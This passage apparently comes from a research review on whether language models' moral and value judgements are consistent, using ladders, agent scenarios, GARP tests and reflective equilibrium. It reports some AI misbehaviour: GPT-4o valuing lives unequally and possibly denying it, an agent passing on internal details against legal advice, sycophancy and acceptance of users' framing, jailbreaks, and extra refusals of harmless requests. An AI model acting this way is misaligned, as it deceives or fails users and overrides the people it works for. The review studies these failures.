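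The fit improved as the language models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled groups of three outcomes and found that preference cycles became rarer, falling below 1 per cent in the largest models. More capable models valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average value of their possible outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models and become stronger with scale.

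The low rate of cycles is good evidence of an approximate ranking. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. However, 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples. If one in 200 were a cycle, there would be more than 100,000 cycles, and no ranking could fit all the choices. The list also mixes trivial outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, with enormous ones, such as an asteroid impact, so many of the comparisons are easy to order consistently.

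Averaging the two orders also hides some of the inconsistency that a user would see. When models had no firm preference, they often gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when forced to choose. Averaging turns these answers into a 50–50 split. Their interpretation is plausible, but a user who asks once gets a definite answer that depends on the order of the options.

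"Scale" in these results mostly means general capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The models came out in 2023 and 2024, and the more capable ones differed from the less capable ones in training as well as size, so the trend does not show that adding parameters makes a model's values coherent.

### Seven-step ladders

A ranking of a fixed set of statements may not extend to new ones. Ajayi and colleagues tested this by taking statements from the same collection and changing one feature of each in small steps. A series of versions about the economy, for example, might run from a deep recession at step 1 to a very mild one at step 7, with the original statement at step 4. A model that prefers the original to some other statement should also prefer an improved version of the original to that other statement.

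Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 146 ladders, which people reviewed and revised. GPT-5.5 then checked them in three ways. For a ladder to pass the first two checks, GPT-5.5 had to prefer the higher step in at least 95 per cent of direct comparisons and put all seven shuffled statements in exactly the right order. For the third, it judged ten times for each pair of neighbouring steps whether only the intended feature changed. The experiment used the 100 ladders that passed all three checks.

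The last check was lenient. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed on every step, while 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ladders unless another check removed them. There is therefore strong evidence for at most nine of the final 100 ladders that every step changes only the intended feature. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring steps.

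In the main experiment, each model compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements from other subjects. For one ladder and one fixed statement, the results form a curve of seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, where each is the share of 20 trials in which the model chose that step over the fixed statement. The curve passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

so it may rise or stay level but never fall. Each model produced 3,000 curves. The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model with extended reasoning and the same model without it as two.

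When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they preferred the higher step in 97.3 per cent of cases on average. But on average only 59.5 per cent of their curves passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1 per cent for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. (A base model has learned to continue text but has not had further training as an assistant.) The 97.3 per cent average excludes the base model, for which the researchers had no direct comparisons. Excluding it from the curves as well raises their average to 62.8 per cent.

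Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. Their results also show little sign that coherence increases with size. GPT-5.4 Mini, the middle of three sizes, had more passing curves than the full model, with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, scored 60.0 per cent, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

This does not refute Mazeika and colleagues, because a low rate of cycles and a low rate of passing curves can occur together. The comparison by size also rests mainly on one family of three models. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which may itself make the small models' choices more uniform.

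### What a passing curve measures

A completely flat curve passes the test, so a model that always chose the fixed statement would score 100 per cent even if it ignored every change in the ladder. Flat curves can also be reasonable. For example, someone choosing between preventing a war and each of seven salaries may choose to prevent the war every time. A flat curve therefore gives no evidence of incoherence, and hardly any evidence that the model responds to the changes.

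Flat curves probably explain part of the best score. Ajayi and colleagues describe Opus 4.6's average curves as notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1 per cent of its curves passed, but only 58.0 per cent showed a statistically significant rising trend, so at least 22.1 per cent of its curves passed without a significant rise. By contrast, 86.1 per cent of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves without reasoning rose significantly, but only 25.3 per cent passed. It usually responded to the changes, but not in perfect order.

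The test is also very strict. A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 fails because the fifth rate is lower than the fourth, a difference of one answer in 20. Each curve has six steps between neighbouring rates. If each step independently had a 92 per cent chance of not falling, only about 61 per cent of curves would pass, so the average pass rate corresponds to a fall at about one step in 12. The models still depart from the ordering they gave in direct comparisons, but less than a failure rate of 40 per cent suggests.

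Only some of these falls amount to a cycle. Suppose a model prefers step 5 to step 4 in a direct comparison, but chooses step 4 over a fixed statement in 60 per cent of trials and step 5 over it in only 40 per cent. Its majority choices then form a cycle, because step 5 beats step 4, step 4 beats the statement and the statement beats step 5. If step 4 instead beats the statement in 95 per cent of trials and step 5 beats it in 90 per cent, there is no cycle. The pass rate does not distinguish between the two cases. Counting the falls that cross 50 per cent would be more useful for an audit, since those change which option the model recommends.

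The effect of extended reasoning depends on the measure. Six models took the test both with and without it:

| Model | Curves that pass: reasoning off | On | Curves with a significant rise: reasoning off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
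| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

With reasoning, more curves passed in five of the six models, with large gains in the GPT-5.4 family. But significant rises became less common in all six. Some of the improvement may come from models choosing the same option at every step, rather than ordering the steps better. Reporting the pass rate only for curves that change by some minimum amount would help separate the two explanations.

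Two of the more striking results need caution. The supplementary material attributes the base model's score of 10.1 per cent to a strong trend in the wrong direction. But it also describes the trend test as checking for rising preferences, and 87.4 per cent of the base model's curves rose significantly on that test. These two accounts cannot both be right, so the bottom of the range is unreliable. The other result, that models are less coherent on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, rests on one ladder for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species.

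The method itself is practical. The whole experiment cost about $2,750, and an operator could build ladders from the cases its own service handles.

### Four properties of an agent's policy

Libert and colleagues applied similar ideas to agents that have to act. Besides the chemical leak scenario described earlier, they built two others. In one, a technical-support agent with instructions to recommend upgrades to suitable customers is dealing with a confused elderly woman who has already declined an upgrade because of her budget. In the other, a customer asks a financial company's agent what data the company collects. The agent knows the answer but has instructions to link to the online privacy policy instead.

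They varied each scenario in three ways. They described the same facts in five wordings. They set the stakes at five levels, for example by raising the price of the upgrade from a trivial sum to half the customer's monthly pension. Finally, they either left the dilemma open or settled it with further information, such as a manager's permission to stop the leak. In the settled versions, everyone affected prefers the same option and the relevant authority permits it.

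The open version had 25 combinations of wording and level, and each model was tested on each combination 100 times. The two settled versions together had 50 combinations, with 20 runs each. Each of the nine models therefore had 3,500 runs per scenario and 10,500 in total.

Let p̄ⱼ be the share of runs in which an agent takes a given action at level j, averaged over the five wordings. The four properties are:

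- Stability: S = 1 − √(b / 0.30). Here b is the variance between the wordings at the same level, averaged over the levels after subtracting the variance expected from random sampling, and 0.30 is the largest value it can take with five wordings. A score of 1 means that wording makes no difference.
- Monotonicity: M = N / (T − e). N is the difference between p̄₁ and p̄₅, ignoring its sign, T is the sum of all the changes from one level to the next, and e is the extra movement expected from random sampling. If the reversals are no larger than chance would produce, M is 1.
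- Decisiveness: D = 1 − 4 × the average of p̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ). It is 1 if the agent always does the same thing at each level and 0 if it acts half the time at every level.
- Pareto viability: P = 2c − 1, where c is the share of settled cases in which the agent chooses the option that everyone prefers. Guessing scores 0.

For instance, an agent that acts in 90, 60, 30, 10 and 30 per cent of runs at the five levels has N = 0.6 and T = 1.0. Without the correction for chance, M is 0.6. The overall score is (S × M × D × P)^(1/4), where a negative P counts as 0. A zero on any property makes the score zero.

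No model did well on every scenario. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and scores on single scenarios ranged from 0.19 to 1.00. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the privacy question. The 99-point effect of wording mentioned earlier came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which at one level of one scenario almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. Mistral Large was the least affected by wording, but its largest difference was still 46 points.

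Reversals as the stakes rose were less common. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario had a monotonicity score below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.4 also recommended it less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price. As with the ladders, though, an agent that ignores the stakes gets a perfect monotonicity score.

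Decisiveness partly measures the same fault as stability. Suppose an agent always acts under two of the wordings and never under the other three. Its average rate is 40 per cent, so D is only 0.04, even though it always makes the same choice when the wording is fixed. The same split between wordings makes S 0. On the privacy question, six of the nine models had a decisiveness score below 0.20, and Libert and colleagues infer that the same prompt produced opposite verdicts about half the time. That does not follow from the averages alone, because different wordings could have produced the opposite verdicts. An operator needs to know which happened, because fixed instructions would help only if the differences in wording were the cause.

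### Whether three scenarios support the conclusion

Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot meaningfully apply to current agents based on language models. Three scenarios are enough to support part of this claim. One clear failure shows that a model lacks a coherent policy across all deployments, and every model scored 0.64 or less on at least one scenario. With 100 runs for each wording, chance cannot explain a difference of 99 points.

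These results are not enough to show how often agents fail. The researchers call three scenarios a small sample and present the scores as an illustration of the method, not a ranking of models. They also chose dilemmas in which both actions are defensible, where small changes in wording are most likely to change the decision. When they varied the names, tools and wording in their insider-trading test, where one option is plainly wrong, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rules in 27,000 runs. The models may have recognised a published test, as the researchers point out, but their verdicts may also be far more stable when the answer is clear.

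The conclusion also depends on what an alignment target requires. If a target permits either action in an open dilemma, an agent that alternates between them has not violated it. The agent then needs to choose correctly once the dilemma is settled, and its other properties do not reliably show whether it will. On the privacy question, GPT-5.4 was unstable and indecisive in the open version but had a perfect score in the settled ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive on the same question, but its Pareto viability was only 0.43, meaning it took the wrong option in more than a quarter of the settled cases. In some of these, it insisted on giving the customer details from internal documents after the legal team had said that the documents contained errors.

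Four models scored at least 0.98 on the chemical leak, which suggests that alignment can apply to a particular agent in a particular job. The evidence supports testing each deployment with several wordings before relying on it, but is too limited to support conclusions about language-model agents in general.

### A priced survey of moral choices

Seror (2024) applied GARP to moral questions in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*. He asked 39 models how far they agreed with five claims, on a scale from 0 to 5. One claim was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many. Each model answered 161 times, each time choosing from a restricted set of combinations of answers.

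The restriction works like a budget. With two questions, a round might allow only answers a and b for which 2a + b = 6. Agreeing one point more with the first claim then means agreeing two points less with the second. Another round might use a + 2b = 6, which reverses the trade-off. A respondent's ideal answer is not always the highest one, so a round can also make one coefficient negative, which means agreement with both claims has to rise together. If a model has stable moral preferences, its choices under all these constraints should satisfy GARP.

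None of the models satisfied it strictly, but strict compliance may have been impossible. Seror offered 100 randomly drawn combinations in each round so that the models would not have to do arithmetic, and these may have left out the one a consistent model would have chosen. He therefore compared each model's degree of consistency with that of simulated respondents who chose at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95 per cent of these respondents.

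If all the models had chosen at random, about two would have passed, so some of the seven that passed probably have approximately stable preferences. But the other 32 did not pass, which hardly supports the "surprising degree of coherence" that Seror finds across models. The seven included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as well as GPT-4. A model can also pass with little moral thought. The seven models' estimated ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A respondent who always picked the combination nearest the middle would satisfy GARP if each round offered every combination that the constraint allows.

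Other tests focus more on how models respond over the course of questioning. *TrolleyBench* measures whether yes-or-no answers to moral dilemmas stay consistent through clarifying and contradictory follow-up questions, and how much the answers vary. The Moral Consistency Pipeline continuously generates new ethical scenarios and measures how stable a model's moral responses are across them.

### Conflicts that share no scale

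A ladder works only if there is one quantity to increase, and Libert and colleagues deliberately limit monotonicity to such cases. When several values change at once, the right verdict depends on how much of one is worth giving up for another, which is itself morally disputed.

The ventilator answers J1, J2 and J3 can therefore pass every test of this kind. A tester could vary how many more years of life the younger patient stands to gain, and a chatbot that follows J2 would give her the ventilator whenever she has more to gain. Its verdicts would be monotone, and its ranking of any group of patients by years to gain would be transitive. These tests would not reveal that the same chatbot also tells people that no patient may get less care because of age, since that prohibition has no place on a scale of years gained.

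Mazeika and colleagues report a similar conflict in a real model. From GPT-4o's choices between saving different numbers of lives in different countries, they estimated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny this preference if asked outright. Choices with that exchange rate can be transitive and satisfy GARP, because a utility function may assign lives unequal values. These choices conflict with the principle that everyone's life counts the same, but a test that collects only choices doesn't record that principle. To detect the conflict, an auditor has to put the stated principle and the choices in one set and add the bridge premise that trading lives at ten to one treats some as worth less than others.

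## What consistency does not show

A system can pass every consistency test and still give bad advice. The easiest way to pass is to say very little. A chatbot that refuses every question never contradicts itself, and one that hedges every answer rarely does. If hospital staff ask who should get the last ventilator and the chatbot replies that age, life expectancy and fairness may all matter, its answer is compatible with any policy the hospital might choose. The share of questions answered reveals refusals but not hedges, so an auditor should also count the answers that rule out at least one option the hospital is considering.

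The chatbot could also pass by applying one bad rule without exception. Suppose it always gives scarce treatment to the patient who can pay most. Its ranking of patients is transitive, its verdicts are monotone in wealth, and rewording the question doesn't change its answer. Of the four properties that Libert and colleagues measured in agents, only Pareto viability could expose this rule, and only if a test case included a rich patient who wanted somebody else to go first. A careful adviser who weighs need, benefit and fairness has many more opportunities to contradict herself, so she could easily score lower.

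### Many incompatible sets are consistent

Coherence theories of justification hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. The classic objection is that many incompatible sets of beliefs are equally coherent. Of the eight ways to accept or reject J1, J2 and J3, consistency excludes only accepting all three. Where questions are independent, it excludes nothing. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete sets of answers, all of them consistent and at most one of them entirely correct.

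Coherentists usually reply that coherence requires much more than consistency. The beliefs also have to support and explain one another, and ten unrelated verdicts can be consistent without doing so. They add that people cannot choose their starting point freely. A novel may be perfectly coherent, but nobody's experience supports it as a description of the world. In ethics, firm judgements about cases partly take the place of experience. Almost everyone is surer that torturing a child for fun is wrong than of any theory that would permit it.

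This reply leaves far fewer sets to choose from, but it works only if we have some reason to trust the starting judgements. Someone who grew up believing that rich people deserve better care could build a coherent morality around that belief. The reply is weaker still for a chatbot, because further training can make its answers fit together better without giving it any new evidence about what is right.

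### A model that became steadier without judging better

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested whether a language model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model, which they call the 4B model.

The training dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model found 185 candidates and encoded each as a premise P about the situation and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver then accepted a dilemma only if P ∧ D₁ and P ∧ D₂ were each possible but P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ was not, which means that somebody could fulfil either duty but not both. It accepted 156. The solver checks only the encoding, not whether it matches the story, and the encoding cannot express that one duty outweighs the other.

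For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then judged every pair of arguments in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons. Training made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners. The reward was not based on known correct answers, so it did not directly penalise a wrong verdict or a false premise.

The researchers compared the model before and after training on ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas, 1,391 posts from people asking for everyday advice, and 709 fables:

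| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (MoralChoice) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect (posts) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story (posts) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing (posts) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral out of five (fables) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but none of the last three measures shows a clear improvement in its judgement. It also used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "although" less often, and the reward favoured words like "must" above every other feature that the researchers tracked. They suggest, but have not tested, that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one from the easiest available premise, which is whatever the user has already assumed.

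The model itself scored whether its replies accepted the user's framing. It flagged 5.2 per cent of the replies from before training, while a larger model flagged 54.3 per cent of the same replies. The percentages therefore mean little, although both models found an increase after training. The fables have agreed answers, but matching a fable to its moral tests interpretation at least as much as moral judgement.

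De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues count siding with the narrator as a failure of validity, but it is also a failure of consistency. Suppose two flatmates quarrel, each asks the chatbot about it, and the chatbot contradicts itself by telling each that they are right and the other is wrong. The experiment therefore shows, in part, that one kind of consistency can improve while another does not. An audit that checked both conversations together would find this conflict, but swapping the order of the options would not.

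A result from one small model is enough to refute the assumption that steadier verdicts must be better. It cannot show how often verdicts become steadier without becoming better, or whether this happens in much larger models. The researchers trained each version only once, and their margins of error cover differences between test items but not between training runs, so a second run might not have lost accuracy on the fables. Two variants of the training support the result. Both also made verdicts steadier without improving judgement, and both sided with the narrator more often than the main version did.

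The gain in steadiness was also limited to the task. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5 per cent of cases, up from 29.9 per cent before training. Putting four chosen examples in the prompt, without training, worked better on some measures and worse on others. Verdict changes on MoralChoice fell to 2.1 per cent and siding with the narrator fell to 26.8 per cent, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0 per cent.

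### When training for consistency helps

Training can also target consistency directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) observed that a model may answer a plain question well but answer badly when the user adds an opinion or a jailbreak (text designed to get round the model's safety training). One of their methods takes the model's answer to the plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when the text is added. A second method makes the model's internal processing of the two prompts more alike.

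The test for sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user, used factual multiple-choice questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer. With the first method, the rate at which Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer rose from 67.8 to 79.5 per cent, and its accuracy on questions without a suggestion did not fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0 to 89.2 per cent.

The effect on jailbreaks was much larger. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious. After training, it answered 73.1 per cent of one set of these, down from 98.1 per cent. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training would reduce these refusals.

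These results are compatible with the DeepMind experiment. Irpan and colleagues trained the model to resist a specific influence and had a good answer for it to copy, while De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded persuasive arguments and found that this made verdicts steadier. Copying the answer to the plain question also limits what consistency training can achieve. If a model is right about 80 per cent of plain questions and 60 per cent of questions with a user's opinion added, perfect training of this kind would raise the second figure to 80 per cent at most. Where the plain answer is wrong, the model learns to give that wrong answer more consistently. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, and they trained only on prompts where the model had originally behaved safely.

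The developer also has to decide which parts of a prompt are irrelevant. A user's guess at the answer to a mathematics problem is clearly irrelevant, but people can disagree about which details are relevant to a moral question. A developer who trained a chatbot to give the same advice whatever the patients' ages would be building in something close to J1.

### Revising principles and cases together

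Once an audit has found a conflict, somebody has to decide which judgement to give up. The best-known method for this is reflective equilibrium, in which one starts with judgements about a subject, looks for principles that account for them, and revises whichever side seems less secure until the two agree. Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics (Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). Norman Daniels defended a wide version that also considers background theories. For the hospital, these might include theories of fairness and evidence about how well doctors can predict life expectancy.

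In this method, judgements can be general as well as about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgements at every level of generality. So J1 counts as a judgement if the hospital already accepts it, and the hospital can also try it out as a principle that explains other judgements.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model. It contains a fixed list of sentences and their negations, and the inferences that connect them. An agent has commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three aims:

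- Account (A): the theory entails the commitments and has few other consequences.
- Systematicity (S): the theory has few principles and many consequences.
- Faithfulness (F): the agent keeps its initial commitments.

The total score is a weighted sum. In their examples it is

Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F

The agent finds the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

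In one example, the agent starts with four commitments, one of which contradicts another. A single principle can explain three of them, so the agent adopts that principle and gives up the fourth. In another example, two incompatible results have the same top score, and a random choice determines which one the agent reaches. The classic objection to coherence theories, that incompatible sets of beliefs can be equally coherent, therefore applies to this method too, although faithfulness excludes sets that are far from the agent's initial commitments. Critics such as Richard Brandt have called reflective equilibrium too conservative. In the model, how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness.

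If the list contains only J1, J2 and J3, the weights affect how many judgements are kept, but the formulas don't favour any one judgement over the others. With the weights above, keeping only J1, only J2 or only J3 gives the same top score of about 0.956. If 0.05 of the weight moves from systematicity to faithfulness, the best results keep two of the three, and every pair scores the same.

Other answers can break the tie. Suppose the chatbot has also said that no patient may get less dialysis because of age, and that no patient may get less surgery because of age. Both follow from J1. With the original weights, the best result now keeps J1 and these two answers and gives up J2 and J3. If the two extra answers had followed from J2 instead, the best result would have kept J2. As with the preference for the largest consistent subsets, the outcome depends on which questions the staff happened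 to ask.

The basic model also leaves out how strongly the agent holds each commitment, although Beisbart and colleagues note that one could add weights for this. A hospital can use the model to work out what follows from its priorities, but it still needs reasons for choosing among J1, J2 and J3.

### Reasons for giving up each judgement

The argument against J1 is that it is too broad. Hospitals stop offering some screening tests above a certain age because the tests would do older patients more harm than good. This gives patients less care because of their age, but few people would call it wrong. The hospital could replace J1 with a narrower rule that nobody may treat an older person's life as worth less. That rule may be compatible with J2 and J3, but critics of J2 will say that counting years does treat an older person's life as worth less.

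J2 has a different weakness. Poverty and disability often shorten people's lives, so a rule that favours whoever would gain more years tends to give poor and disabled people lower priority. It also requires doctors to predict life expectancy in an emergency. But if the ventilator works, it gives the younger patient 40 more years or the older one eight, so drawing lots would yield 24 years on average, 16 fewer than following J2.

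The objection to J3 is again that the policy depends on life expectancy rather than age. The hospital can test its view by imagining a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old with the same number of years to gain. If it would draw lots between them, age alone does not decide its policy, although the policy still usually disadvantages older patients.

J1 is the easiest to fault as worded, because the screening example counts against it even when there are enough ventilators. But narrowing J1 does not decide who gets the ventilator. The hospital also has to decide whether the years a patient stands to gain are a fair basis for choosing, and it should consider other scarce treatments, such as organ transplants, to do so. If it would reject a years-gained rule for those, it has to either find a relevant difference between the two treatments or adopt a different ventilator policy.

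### The odd one out may be right

One way to make a set of judgements consistent is to remove the one that conflicts with all the others. The program by He and colleagues favours this repair because it aims to keep the largest consistent subset of claims. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, the agent also tends to drop commitments that have few connections to the rest. Both approaches are reasonable if isolated claims are usually mistakes, but they can suppress a valid minority view.

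A chatbot might say in nine answers about different treatments that relatives decide for any patient who cannot speak. In a tenth, it might say that a patient who can answer by blinking must decide for herself. Removing the tenth answer is the smallest change that restores consistency, but that answer may be the only one that considers patients who can communicate without speaking.

The other nine answers may also not be independent evidence, because they may all depend on the assumption that someone who cannot speak cannot decide, which the model could have picked up from its training text. If they do, there is only one reason on each side. An auditor should therefore compare the reasons behind the answers instead of counting the answers.

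People can also still disagree after careful thought. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in which every member reaches an equilibrium individually, and found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. The hospital should therefore record each judgement it removes and why, so that somebody affected by the decision can argue for restoring the judgement.

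### Evaluating reasons as well as verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues treat consistency across similar cases as only one of four marks of a reasonable agent. The agent's verdicts should also fall within an acceptable range, it should be able to justify them with adequate reasons, and its mistakes should be reasonable. They particularly stress justification, because people who know an agent's reasons can predict how it will respond to new cases.

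A fluent justification is weak evidence that a model has reasons of its own, because the model may be imitating moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 article in *Nature*. The other two difficulties they identify are that moral decisions depend on many considerations that change with the context, and that a system used around the world has to serve people with different moral views. They propose combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, quotes their view that proof of moral competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

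Consistency can test whether a stated reason is the real one. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification has value only if the agent would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases. Suppose the chatbot gives the ventilator to the 40-year-old and says it did so because that patient would gain more years of life. The auditor can then describe a 40-year-old whose illness leaves her five years and a 70-year-old who would gain 15. If the number of years gained is decisive, the chatbot should choose the 70-year-old. If it still chooses the younger patient in several wordings of the case, its stated reason does not explain its verdicts, and age may be influencing them directly. This result would also support J3 as a description of what the chatbot does.

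A model could pass this test because it has learned how such cases usually go, so Snoswell and colleagues also recommend drawing on research into whether the reasoning a model writes down produces its answer. The DeepMind experiment gives one reason to doubt that it does. Its main training method rewarded the final answers but not the notes the model wrote beforehand, and after training the answers shared 35 per cent less vocabulary with the notes. Different words can express the same reasoning, so this does not prove that the stated justifications were false.

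Snoswell and colleagues also hope to collect examples of good moral reasoning, train a program to recognise it, and use that program to train better models. The DeepMind experiment is a warning about this plan. Before training, the model agreed with human raters 78.5 per cent of the time when its preference between two arguments did not depend on their order. Yet rewarding the arguments it preferred changed its style more than its judgement. The experiment does not fully test the plan, because the small model being trained also acted as the judge and rewarded an overall impression of each argument.

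Snoswell and colleagues would instead divide a justification into steps and compare each step with the work of human experts. For J2, an evaluator could check separately whether the chatbot identified how many years each patient stood to gain, considered the objection about age, drew a conclusion that followed from its stated reasons, and applied those reasons to the 70-year-old.
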